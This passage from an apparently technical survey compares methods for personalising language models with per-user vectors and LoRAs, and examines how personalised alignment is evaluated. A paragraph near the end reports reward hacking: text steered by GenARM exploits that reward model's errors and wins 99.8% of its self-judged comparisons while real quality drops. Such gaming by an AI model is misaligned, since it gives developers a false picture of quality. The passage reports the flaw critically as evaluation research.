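Without style instructions, PsPLUG scored slightly higher than Persona-Plug on most LaMP measures, such as 0.167 against 0.158 on ROUGE-1 for headlines. With style instructions, PsPLUG came first or second in over 80% of the combinations of style, task and measure. Instructions to be warm or critical lowered the other methods' scores the most, while instructions to be concise raised some scores. A model could score well on word overlap by ignoring the instruction and imitating the user, so Song and colleagues also had a language model and human raters judge how well tweets followed each style. PsPLUG scored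 highest on all four styles.

### Moving a vector to another base model

The vectors in Persona-Plug and PsPLUG work only with the base model they were trained with. An operator who replaces that model has to retrain the shared parts and may have to recompute every user's vector. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) separates the user's vector from the base model. Each person has a vector of 128 numbers, and an adapter turns it into 24 soft-prompt vectors for a particular base model. A vector learned with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model also worked with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and only a new adapter had to be trained.

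Each person in the training data has a vector of free parameters, as in P-RLHF, fitted so that the base model assigns a high probability to what that person wrote. An encoder learns to predict these vectors from people's posts, and its prediction serves as the starting vector for a new person. Fitting can then continue for 60 steps on the new person's posts, which takes about 30 seconds. To make the adapter use the vector, training also requires the model to predict a person's text better with their own vector than with someone else's, by a set margin.

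Cho and Cheong tested whether a user's personality shows in the conditioned model's answers to interview questions, using 360 people who were not in the training data. Scorers trained on human writing predicted each person's side of the Myers-Briggs axes, such as introvert or extravert, from these answers with an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Reimplementations of Persona-Plug and another vector method reached 0.63 and 0.64, and giving each person somebody else's vector reduced the score to 0.50. On two other collections of writing, labelled with the Big Five personality traits, the method was not clearly better than the others. The Myers-Briggs labels come from users' own forum profiles, and people on such forums may write about their type, which would make it unusually easy to detect. The test is also weak evidence about user satisfaction, since an introvert may not want an introverted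 assistant.

### Forecasting how preferences change

Averaging a person's whole history gives a review from 2018 the same weight as one from last week. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict how the person's writing will change. In the paper's example, a reader's early book reviews are poetic and the recent ones analyse plot structure. For a new novel, a static profile produced bland praise, while LATTE produced an analysis of the narrative structure.

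LATTE works in three stages:

1. It turns each past review into a vector of 1,024 numbers and subtracts a weighted average of up to 16 other people's earlier reviews of the same item. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is the user's state at that time.
2. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the next state.
3. Another small network turns the prediction into a single soft token. A sentence in the prompt tells the base model that this token represents the user's current preference.

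The subtraction removes what any review of the item would contain. If a review's vector is the sum of an item part $c$ and a personal part $s_u$, and the other reviewers' vectors are $c + s_v$, then

$$(c + s_u) - \sum_v w_v (c + s_v) = s_u - \sum_v w_v s_v,$$

because the weights add up to 1. The weights favour reviewers who resemble the user, so the state describes how a person differs from similar people. For someone who writes much as they do, little remains except noise, and scaling the remainder to length 1 magnifies that noise.

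Whether recent behaviour is a better guide than an average depends on how fast preferences drift. Suppose a user's state moves by $g$ per session in a constant direction, and each observation has noise with total variance $V$. After ten sessions, the average of the observations lags 5.5 sessions behind the next state, while the latest observation lags by one. Their expected squared errors are

$$30.25\,g^2 + 0.1\,V \qquad \text{and} \qquad g^2 + V.$$

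The average is better when $g$ is below about 18% of the noise, $\sqrt V$. A forecast is meant to remove the lag while still smoothing out some of the noise.

On Amazon reviews of books, films and music, LATTE scored 0.259 on ROUGE-L. The best competing method, which compresses the history into 16 soft tokens, scored 0.245. A plain average of past reviews scored 0.219, and the base model without personalisation scored 0.176. LATTE's lead over averaging the same states was 0.012 for users with 8 to 15 past reviews and 0.024 for those with 32 or more. On the book reviews, using the true next state instead of the forecast raised the score only from 0.265 to 0.274, so better forecasting alone would add little.

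These results don't quite establish that drift is the reason. Giving the latest state extra weight scored 0.235, below the 0.240 from averaging all the states equally. The recurrent network may have gained more from learning which past reviews are informative than from their order. Running it on shuffled histories would distinguish between the two explanations.

Training all of LATTE's parts together with only the text-prediction loss caused a familiar failure in which different users' vectors became almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 instead of 0.42. The score on books fell to 0.215. The base model could write a plausible review from the item's description, so the vector added little. LATTE avoids this by first training the forecaster to match users' actual next states.

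LATTE's data requirements would be hard to meet outside a review site. Its filters, which required long histories and enough fellow reviewers, removed about four in five Amazon users. A chatbot would also need many people to respond to the same item, but most of its conversations are unique.

### Shifting hidden states

PerFit, which its developers presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, intervenes inside the model. At every layer, a language model represents each token by a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. PerFit adapts the model by shifting these states in a few directions, with one part of the shift common to all users and another part personal. In its simplest form, such a change would be

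$$h \leftarrow h + V(c + s_u),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, $c$ is the collective shift and $s_u$ the personal one. P-RLHF divides its soft prompts in the same way.

The shift takes up no space in the prompt. In the simple form above, it is the same for every token, whereas the change a LoRA makes depends on the input. PerFit has to train the personal part in a second stage, after the collective part. Chen and colleagues left PerFit out of their comparison because it relies on users with long histories, and they were testing adaptation to new users from one to eight interactions.

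### Generating a LoRA

Profile-to-PEFT generates a LoRA from a user's profile. A LoRA can change a model more thoroughly than a few extra tokens can. For each weight matrix to be adapted, a hypernetwork takes the profile's vector and learned vectors that identify the layer and the matrix, and outputs the corresponding $A$ and $B$. During training, the system attaches the generated LoRA to the frozen base model and measures how well the model predicts the user's later behaviour. It uses the prediction error to update the hypernetwork, so training doesn't require examples of good LoRAs.

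Tan and colleagues' hypernetwork took 0.57 seconds per new user, compared with 19 to 23 seconds for training a private module. Training the hypernetwork took 7.5 hours, so it saves time overall only after about 1,500 users. For users unlike those in training, the classification score (F1) rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 when the training data covered 50 clusters of users instead of 10, while adding more users made little difference.

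The profile includes past items chosen for the current request, so each request gets its own LoRA. An operator who wants to store one LoRA per person could leave those items out. With only the written summary, classification accuracy for unusual users was 56.2%, compared with 58.1% for the full profile and 53.2% for the base model.

A test with the wrong profile casts some doubt on how much of the gain is personal. Classification accuracy was still 57.0% with what the paper calls a "random user profile". If that means another person's profile, as the label suggests, nearly four-fifths of the gain over the base model had nothing to do with the individual. In text generation, the random profile removed about two-thirds of the gain in ROUGE-1. Shuffling the profiles lowered classification accuracy further, to 53.5%, but the paper doesn't explain how random and shuffled profiles differ.

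Generating a LoRA is especially attractive on a phone, which can run a small language model but has too little memory to train one. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, from a team at Google, reuses the phone's own language model as the encoder, adding a small LoRA for that job. The encoder turns eight examples of the user's writing into a vector. For each $A$ or $B$ matrix in the generated LoRA, one layer reduces this vector to 16 numbers, and a second layer expands them into the matrix, using them roughly as weights on 16 learned matrices.

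With a base model of 1 billion weights and LoRAs of rank 4, the extra parts have 14 million weights. The phone can delete them once it has produced the user's LoRA, which has 630,000 weights. The table shows each method's average ROUGE-1 for this setup, followed in brackets by the share of users for whom the method beat a single LoRA that everyone shares.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
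|---|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.2 |
| Shared LoRA, examples in the prompt | 32.6 (37%) | 23.1 (3%) | 41.0 (47%) |
| Private LoRA, trained | 33.3 (60%) | 26.8 (60%) | 41.3 (50%) |
| Private LoRA, generated | 34.1 (77%) | 27.7 (79%) | 41.7 (55%) |

The gains are only about a point on reviews and posts, but most users benefit. The trained LoRAs had just eight examples and two training steps, so this comparison is weak evidence about users with more data. When each user received a LoRA generated from somebody else's examples, the score on reviews fell to 31.9, below that of the shared LoRA. The generated LoRAs therefore contain information about the individual. The Google team expects the method to work poorly for people who differ from everyone in the training data, and suggests that such users would need a LoRA trained on their own examples.

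### Scaling a shared LoRA

LatentPersonal, which Chen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, stores far less for each person. Everyone shares the two LoRA matrices, and the user vector $z$ goes between them:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A = \sum_{i=1}^{r} z_i\, b_i a_i^\top.$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is a square matrix with the numbers of $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $b_i$ is a column of $B$, and $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. A LoRA of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simple changes to the weights, and $z_i$ sets the strength of the $i$-th change for this user. If the first change made answers more detailed, a user with $z_1 = 2$ would get twice as much of it, and a user with $z_1 = -1$ would get the reverse. (Training gives no guarantee that the changes have such neat meanings.)

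For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a private LoRA of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers per user, while the diagonal needs 8. LatentPersonal uses the same $z$ at every layer, so a model with 64 such matrices still needs 8 numbers per user. Private LoRAs for those matrices would need 4.19 million, the same number that OPPU stores. LatentPersonal's main experiments used rank 16, so each user had 16 numbers.

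This layout also solves the batching problem with private LoRAs. The model can compute

$$W_0 x + B\big(z \odot (A x)\big),$$

in which only the multiplication by $z$ differs between users. The operator can therefore process requests from many people together. In exchange, a person can only have more, less or the reverse of changes that the shared matrices already contain.

### Inferring the vector from a few interactions

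The encoder runs the frozen base model on the user's past interactions, each consisting of a request and the response that suited the user. It averages the model's final hidden states over the tokens of each interaction, then over all the interactions. A small network turns this average into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in $z$. Averaging discards the number of interactions, so the encoder cannot directly allow for greater uncertainty when it has only one.

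In each round of training, the encoder infers $z$ from a support set of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of a user's interactions. The model then predicts the responses in a query set of four of the user's other interactions. The size of the support set varies at random to prepare the encoder for users with different amounts of data.

The split gives $z$ no reason to store the topics of the support set, but only the KL penalty discourages it from doing so. Chen and colleagues derive this penalty from an information bottleneck. In theory, training should maximise

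$$I(z; \Delta\theta^*) - \beta\, I(z; D),$$

where $D$ is the support set and $\Delta\theta^*$ is the ideal change to the model's weights for this user. The first term rewards information that helps to find the ideal change, and the second charges for everything $z$ retains about the support set. Nobody knows the ideal change, so the system minimises a practical substitute:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss on the query set} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|D)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

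Averaged over users, the KL term is at least $I(z; D)$, so reducing it limits how much information $z$ can retain about $D$. Chen and colleagues use $\beta = 0.01$. If each of the 16 numbers had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence would be 13.1, adding 0.13 to the loss.

The prior in this design is centred on $z = 0$, which switches the LoRA off, so the penalty pulls each user's model towards the unadapted base model rather than one adapted to a typical user. P-RLHF, by contrast, gives an unknown user the vector that summarises everyone's preferences.

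### How much each part contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time and report the results in the appendix. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with a personal assistant. For the content score, GPT-4.1-mini rates from 1 to 10 how well the substance of a response suits the user's history.

| Version | ROUGE-1, 1 example | Content, 1 example | Content, 8 examples |
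|---|---|---|---|
| LatentPersonal | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| $z$ held fixed, LoRA trained for each user | 0.381 | 5.66 | 6.12 |
| No $z$ | 0.355 | 4.72 | 5.51 |
| No KL penalty | 0.268 | 4.57 | 4.64 |

Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing the user vector. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the information bottleneck. But a penalty a tenth as strong as the usual one brought ROUGE-1 back to 0.390, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty helps by controlling the size of $z$. Without a penalty, $z$ can grow while $B$ shrinks to match, as with PReF's weights and base rewards. Even a weak penalty would prevent this, whether or not it also removes irrelevant details.

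The vector can be very small. With one example, four numbers scored 0.417 on ROUGE-1, 16 scored 0.416 and 64 scored 0.396.

### LatentPersonal against other methods

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on HiCUPID, PRISM, PersonaMem (long-term conversations that reveal preferences indirectly) and PIR (responses matched to written personas). None of the test users appeared in training. The table gives content scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The best rival is the highest-scoring other method.

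| Dataset | Best rival, 1 example | LatentPersonal, 1 example | Best rival, 8 examples | LatentPersonal, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 5.64 (Profile-to-PEFT) | 5.95 | 6.26 (private LoRA) | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.15 (Profile-to-PEFT) | 4.28 | 5.84 (examples in the prompt) | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 5.97 (private LoRA) | 6.14 | 6.40 (private LoRA) | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.28 (private LoRA) | 4.38 | 6.67 (private LoRA) | 6.58 |

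LatentPersonal leads on all four datasets with one example, but with eight, another method matches or beats it on three. Its leads are also small compared with the margins of error, which are about 0.3 to 0.5 points for each score. A user-by-user comparison would be more precise, since all the methods had the same test users, but the paper doesn't report one. The lead on all four datasets is still some evidence of a real advantage with very little data.

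LatentPersonal's advantage over putting a user's examples in the prompt disappears as data accumulates. With Llama and 16 examples, prompting earned a higher content score than LatentPersonal on all three datasets that Chen and colleagues tested at that size, including 7.32 against 6.64 on PersonaMem. With Qwen instead of Llama, the two methods were roughly level on HiCUPID and PRISM, and LatentPersonal was ahead on PersonaMem. However, a long prompt slows down every response. With eight examples on HiCUPID, responses took 2.2 seconds with the examples in the prompt and 0.9 seconds with LatentPersonal.

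The time needed to adapt to a new user also depends on the number of examples:

| Method | 1 example, seconds | 8 examples, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-Plug | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| LatentPersonal | 0.022 | 0.068 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Private LoRA, trained | 0.372 | 0.364 |

LatentPersonal is faster than Profile-to-PEFT when given one interaction and slower when given eight, because the base model has to process every example. Both delays are short compared with the time it takes to generate the response, and an operator can store $z$ and reuse it.

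### Swapping and blending vectors

On HiCUPID, Chen and colleagues ran a swap test like the one by Ma and colleagues. They kept each user's test questions the same but replaced the user's vector, either with another user's (averaging over five substitutes) or with the average vector of the training users. They also trained an ordinary LoRA shared by all users.

| Vector | ROUGE-1, 1 example | ROUGE-1, 8 examples | Content, 1 example | Content, 8 examples |
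|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.416 | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| Average of training users | 0.379 | 0.385 | 5.64 | 5.63 |
| Another user's | 0.337 | 0.308 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| None, one shared LoRA | 0.371 | – | 5.38 | – |

The vector clearly matters here. A stranger's vector did worse than the average vector, as expected if each vector describes a particular person. A stranger's vector also did more harm when the system had inferred it from eight examples instead of one, which suggests that vectors become more individual with more examples.

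The base model had a content score of 3.57. The shared LoRA raised it to 5.38, and the user's own vector from one example raised it to 5.95. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from training on other people's data, which taught the model what responses in this dataset look like.

For the interpolation test, Chen and colleagues took two users' vectors and moved gradually from one to the other:

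$$z = (1 - t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1.$$

As $t$ increased, the model's responses gradually suited the first user less and the second user more. This is consistent with nearby vectors representing similar preferences, and it would let a system make small adjustments. The published result covers only one pair of users, though, so it doesn't show that the change would be as gradual between other pairs.

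Changing the length of a user's vector gave less regular results. With one example, ROUGE-1 was 0.161 when the vector was multiplied by 0, 0.349 at 0.25, 0.394 at 0.5, 0.383 at 0.75, 0.416 at 1 and 0.381 at 1.5. Personalisation depends on the vector, but the dip at 0.75 is probably noise. If noise can produce differences of 0.01 to 0.03, LatentPersonal's lead over Profile-to-PEFT with one example, 0.416 to 0.402, is too small to mean much.

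Chen and colleagues leave open whether the base model already had the personal behaviours that $z$ brings out or learned them when the shared LoRA was trained. They also did not test preferences that change over time. The encoder ignores the order of interactions, so if a user's tastes changed, old examples would count as much as new ones until the operator removed them.

### The designs side by side

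Most of these designs learn from what people wrote, or from responses that already suited them, rather than from choices between two responses. PsPLUG uses preference pairs, but no person chose between the responses in them. Such data may teach a system to imitate its users more than to satisfy them, but the way the vector connects to the model does not depend on the kind of data. LatentPersonal's encoder could take preference pairs as input, and a DPO loss on the query set could replace response prediction. *WikiPersonas* had already combined an encoder for choices with a prefix and a DPO loss.

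All the methods in the table need more access to the model than a text-only service provides. Training the shared parts also requires gradients from the base model, at least once.

| Design | Stored for each user | Trained once for everyone | Cost for a new user | Access needed when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Plug | a vector for each past item | request encoder, projection, instruction vector | encoding the history | input embeddings |
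| PsPLUG | one vector for a written profile | two small networks, instruction vector | writing and encoding the profile | input embeddings |
| Personality Latents | 128 numbers | encoder, adapter for each base model | one encoder pass, plus 30 seconds of optional fitting | input embeddings, and gradients for the fitting |
| LATTE | a series of states, 1,024 numbers each | forecaster, bridge to the model | a long history and other people's reviews of the same items | input embeddings |
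| PerFit | a personal shift | the collective shift | a round of training | hidden states, and gradients for the training |
| Profile-to-PEFT | a summary and past items, or a generated LoRA | hypernetwork | a summary and one pass, 0.57 seconds | ability to attach a LoRA |
| On-device generator | a LoRA of 630,000 numbers (rank 4, 1-billion-weight model) | LoRA for the encoder, hypernetwork | one pass over eight examples | ability to attach a LoRA |
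| LatentPersonal | 16 numbers | shared LoRA, encoder | one pass over the examples, 0.02 to 0.07 seconds | hidden states, and the inside of the shared LoRA |

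## How personalised alignment is tested, 2024 to 2026

In nearly every test of personalised alignment, the model writes new responses, but the dataset only holds people's verdicts on old ones. The people who gave those verdicts are usually out of reach by the time there is a model to test. For example, suppose a user compared two answers to a question about pensions last year and chose the shorter one. That choice doesn't settle whether the user would like a third answer written by a personalised model.

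Researchers can recruit users to judge the new responses, or they can settle for a substitute.

| Test | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | The system can tell which of two existing responses a person chose | Whether it can write a response the person would choose |
| Word overlap with the user's own text | The model writes somewhat as the user does | Whether the user wants that from an assistant |
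| Language model acting as the user | The new response fits a description of the user, in that model's judgement | Whether the user would agree |
| Live users | These people preferred these responses | Whether other people would, and whether the improvement was personal or general |

Only live users give direct evidence, but researchers must collect new judgements each time the model changes. PReF's test with volunteers is one of the few in which the same people supplied the preferences and judged the results. In "human evaluation", people more often judge on someone else's behalf or, as in the check on Latent DPO, decide whether a text has a given attribute. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call a judgement first-person if it comes from the person the response is for, and third-person otherwise.

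The held-out preference pairs used for testing don't always record choices that people made. The labels in UltraFeedback-P follow GPT-4's scores. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its labels on authorship. The "preferred" response is another text by the same author, or a copy with a few synonyms swapped in, and the "rejected" one comes from a different author or a language model. A reward model that does well on these pairs has learned to recognise an author's style. The standard test set covers only five authors.

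### Who supplied the preferences

PRISM, the field's main source of real people's preferences in open conversation, has over 8,000 conversations and detailed profiles of its 1,500 participants, but little data per person. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses about 22 preference pairs from each of 1,232 training users and 14.5 from each of 139 new ones. If half of a new user's pairs go into fitting a vector, about seven remain for testing, which gives that user's score a margin of error of up to 37 percentage points. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to measure how well a method works on average across many users, but not to identify which individuals it serves well.

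HiCUPID and PersonaMem-v2 get around the shortage by simulating users. Language models wrote the conversations, so every user can have a long history with known preferences. A high score shows that a model can recover a preference that another model wrote into the conversations.

Real chat histories are messier than simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list the lasting traits and preferences of 47 real chatbot users and 30 simulated ones. Human annotators checked the lists and found problems with an additional 22% of the entries for real users. Most of the doubtful entries were based on too little evidence. For example, the model listed a user as learning French after one translation request, and it listed five years of marketing experience for a user who had written a fictional cover letter.

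PRISM also lacks shared pairs, because participants wrote their own prompts. This makes it hard to tell whether two people chose differently because their tastes differ or because their questions did. Methods that learn from a table of users and pairs, such as PReF, also need simulated choices to run on such data. To collect many verdicts on one pair, researchers have to give everyone the same question instead of letting them write their own, and pay for each verdict.

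Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured disagreement in three datasets that do have shared pairs.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Soups* | GPT-4, acting on six named preferences | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | eight reward models | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries | the five busiest annotators | 49% | 27% |

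Both sets of simulated users disagree far more often than the real annotators, though in PersonalLLM usually only one or two of the eight dissent. On the Reddit summaries, each annotator agreed with the majority's choice 81 to 87% of the time, which leaves little for personalisation to improve.

How much it leaves depends on how consistent each person is. If someone gives their settled preference with probability $p$ each time they see a pair, two answers to the same pair agree with probability

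$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer 85% of the time, their $p$ is about 0.92, so no method can predict more than 92% of their choices. Personalisation could then add at most 5 to 11 points to a perfect prediction of the Reddit majority. The 85% is an illustration, because measuring the real figure would require repeating questions. Simulated users are usually perfectly consistent, so they allow higher scores than real people would.

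### Language models acting as the user

In a 2024 study, Dong and colleagues gave language models a person's profile and asked which of two options that person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on US opinion surveys, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. But its PRISM accuracy stayed at 73% when it received only the least informative feature of each profile. It was probably picking the response that most people would prefer, which requires no knowledge of the individual.

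Asking the model how certain it was helped to identify its reliable verdicts. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 91% of the cases it rated as highly certain, but it gave only 120 of 991 cases that rating. Crowd workers who read the survey respondents' profiles predicted their answers about as well as GPT-4 did (63% correct against 62%). Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be that the profiles leave out much of what determines a person's choices.

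Richer evidence about each person has helped only a little. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or choose neutral. The annotators also watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The study then tested whether four language models from 2024 and 2025 could reproduce each annotator's judgements. The table shows the percentage they got right, where guessing gives 33%.

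| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None, average of four models | 45 | 50 |
| Past judgements, average of all set-ups | 48 | 51 |
| Eight judgements with spoken explanations, recommended model | 58 | 56 |

Examples from the annotator being simulated worked 3 to 4 points better than examples from other annotators, so the models did pick up something specific to the individual. But they did not reliably beat a rule that always guesses each annotator's most common label. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the others were the hardest to simulate. This is a problem for personalisation, which matters most for people who differ from the majority.

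*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, tested four language models as judges of whether real users had liked an output. The models had the same context as the users, plus six examples. None did better than always answering "liked", which was right two-thirds of the time because the test matched every disliked output with two liked ones. The result makes these judges poor replacements for users, but it doesn't prove that their predictions were uninformative. A judge that correctly classified 65% of both liked and disliked outputs would do better than chance and still score below the two-thirds baseline.

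A judge's verdict can also depend on how the answers are ordered and labelled. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports checks on a GPT-6 Luna judge. The judge received each comparison in four versions, one for each combination of answer order and A/B labelling. It chose the same answer all four times in only 54 to 55% of comparisons. Order affected its verdicts more than labels did. Averaging the four verdicts cancels a constant bias towards the first answer but doesn't remove inconsistencies specific to one comparison.

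### When an answer merely looks personal

Judges may also reward the appearance of personalisation. In the next stage of their study, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while language models marked 40 to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

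Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a generic answer and a personalised one to each prompt. The personalised answer used only facts that the annotators had marked as relevant. Human raters judged it worse than or equal to the generic one in 54.6% of cases. When the five models acted as judges, they all rated the personalised answers higher than the human raters did. The best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.37, and reward models trained on those ratings reached about 0.3.

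When judging answers, several open models gave extra credit to those that mentioned a fact about the user, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Human raters were indifferent to such mentions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down. Models that made more of these mentions when writing also tended to reward them more when judging. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge could therefore record an improvement that users don't notice.

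The human raters in this study were judging on behalf of strangers, so the users themselves might have valued the answers more or less. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a more favourable result with the same limit. A model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. The nine annotators, all computer science graduate students, read a profile and picked the response that was more personalised and useful for it. Even when the model and the annotators agreed, the person described in the profile may not have preferred the same response.

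Simulated ratings may be more useful for correcting average ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a method for cases where the human raters don't resemble a system's eventual users. The method adds ratings from a language model that plays different kinds of people. In general, a doubly robust estimate combines predicted ratings with weights that make the sample resemble the target population, and it is accurate if either part is right. This can improve an estimate of how well a system serves a population, but it doesn't show what any one user likes.

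### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each test pair came about as follows:

1. The question comes from LaMP-QA, a collection that also supplies the user's past questions and a rubric, which lists what this user needs the answer to cover.
2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a "chosen" response that follows the rubric and a "rejected" one that deliberately avoids it.
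3. Human annotators rate both responses from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrites any that they find unsatisfactory.
4. The reward model passes if it gives the chosen response the higher score.

Chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for fit with the rubric in the final ratings, and rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The chosen responses also scored higher on general helpfulness, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.6, so a reward model can do fairly well by preferring the generally more helpful response. Ma and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the chosen and rejected responses differ only in how well they suit the user.

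The table gives the percentage of pairs that reward models ranked correctly in the benchmark's three subject areas. The personalised models are versions with 8 billion weights.

| Reward model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2, 7B | none | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| VPL, adapted | profile | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
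| SynthesizeMe, adapted | profile | 59.7 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| PAL, adapted | profile | 52.0 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | profile and rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

If the two responses in each pair differed only on matters of personal preference, a model with no information about the user would score 50%. Gemini's 76% therefore shows how much the users' needs overlap with what most people want. Its near-perfect score with the rubric shows that the pairs are easy to judge when the user's needs are stated, so most of the difficulty lies in inferring those needs from the user's history. Adding the raw history to the input of general reward models made them less accurate, but converting it into a predicted rubric first usually restored or improved their scores.

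The low scores of the personalised models aren't a fair test of the original methods. VPL infers a user's vector from their past choices, but this benchmark doesn't include past choices, so Ma and colleagues gave VPL a text profile instead. They made a similar change to PAL and trained all the personalised models on Chatbot Arena data from other people.

The benchmark is also meant to predict which reward models will lead to better text. To test this, the team used six general reward models to steer a small language model, by best-of-16 selection and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model then checked the answers against the users' rubrics.

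The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and text quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For two older personalised benchmarks, it was 0.03 to 0.14. The paper's description of 0.26 and 0.37 as a strong correlation is hard to justify. Six models are too few to establish a difference, since random rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The best reward model on the benchmark also produced the best text with both methods, but the worst one, the smallest InternLM2 model, came second with both.

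### Whether better reward accuracy gives better text

Rezk and colleagues examined the same question for personalised reward models in guided decoding. A response's score for user $u$ in their set-up is

$$s_u(y) = \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the personal reward. Policy accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher $s_u$. It can differ from the reward model's own accuracy for two reasons. The base model's probabilities also count, and a reward model that learned from complete responses now has to score unfinished ones.

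The two accuracies were only weakly rank-correlated, with a Kendall's tau between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. LoRe was a clear exception on the Reddit data, scoring about 82% on both measures. Several other personalised methods ranked responses less accurately than the base model did without any reward.

Policy accuracy is measured only on existing responses, so the team created Pref-LaMP to test newly generated text. It contains researchers' abstracts and their original titles. In each preference pair, the author's title is the chosen response and a similar paper's title is the rejected one. The steered model then writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with the author's. The table gives results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 base models.

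| Method | Reward accuracy, % | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Single reward for everyone | 85.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| PReF, adapted | 51.5 | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

The single reward was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles produced with each were equally good. Simply putting examples from the user in the prompt worked best with base models of 3 billion weights or more, and at 7 billion the most relevant examples beat the best reward method by about three points. With the two smaller base models, the better reward methods did better than examples in the prompt. Current chatbots are far larger than any of these models, so the results at 7 billion are the more useful guide.

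These results are evidence against guided decoding with learned personal rewards, but they are less informative about the adapters in the last section. LatentPersonal, for instance, beat examples in the prompt when data was scarce. Writing titles is also a narrow task. Examples in the prompt show the model what these titles look like, which may account for part of their lead. Since each rejected title belongs to another paper, a reward model can often choose correctly by matching the title to the paper's topic, without learning anything about the author's taste.

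The study also exposes a flaw in a common kind of win rate, in which the same reward model steers the text and judges the result. The model will give high scores to text that exploits its own errors. GenARM, a reward model that scores individual tokens, rated the 7B output it had steered above the unsteered text 99.8% of the time, even though the titles' overlap with the authors' own titles had fallen slightly, from 45.5 to 45.2.

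When Rezk and colleagues tested reward models on PRISM, no personalised model beat a single model shared by all users. Across all of the new users' test choices, the single model was right 64.5% of the time, PReF 62.7% and LoRe 56.5%. LoRe's developers had reported 71% for LoRe and 61% for a single reward model. Rezk and colleagues blame such contradictions on released code that doesn't reproduce published results, missing baselines and different choices of data. Their reward models also started from a language model with only half a billion weights, whereas LoRe's developers used a strong pretrained reward model.

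### Minority users and lost safety behaviour

A method can have high average accuracy and still fail some users. If seven people get 90% and an eighth gets 40%, the average is still 84%. Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated PersonalLLM user whose choices matched the majority's only 33% of the time. A single reward model for all users failed this user, but training a separate reward model for each user succeeded. A shared reward model with user vectors, based on P-RLHF, had the highest average accuracy but only partly captured this user's preferences, because it relies on data from similar users and this user had none.

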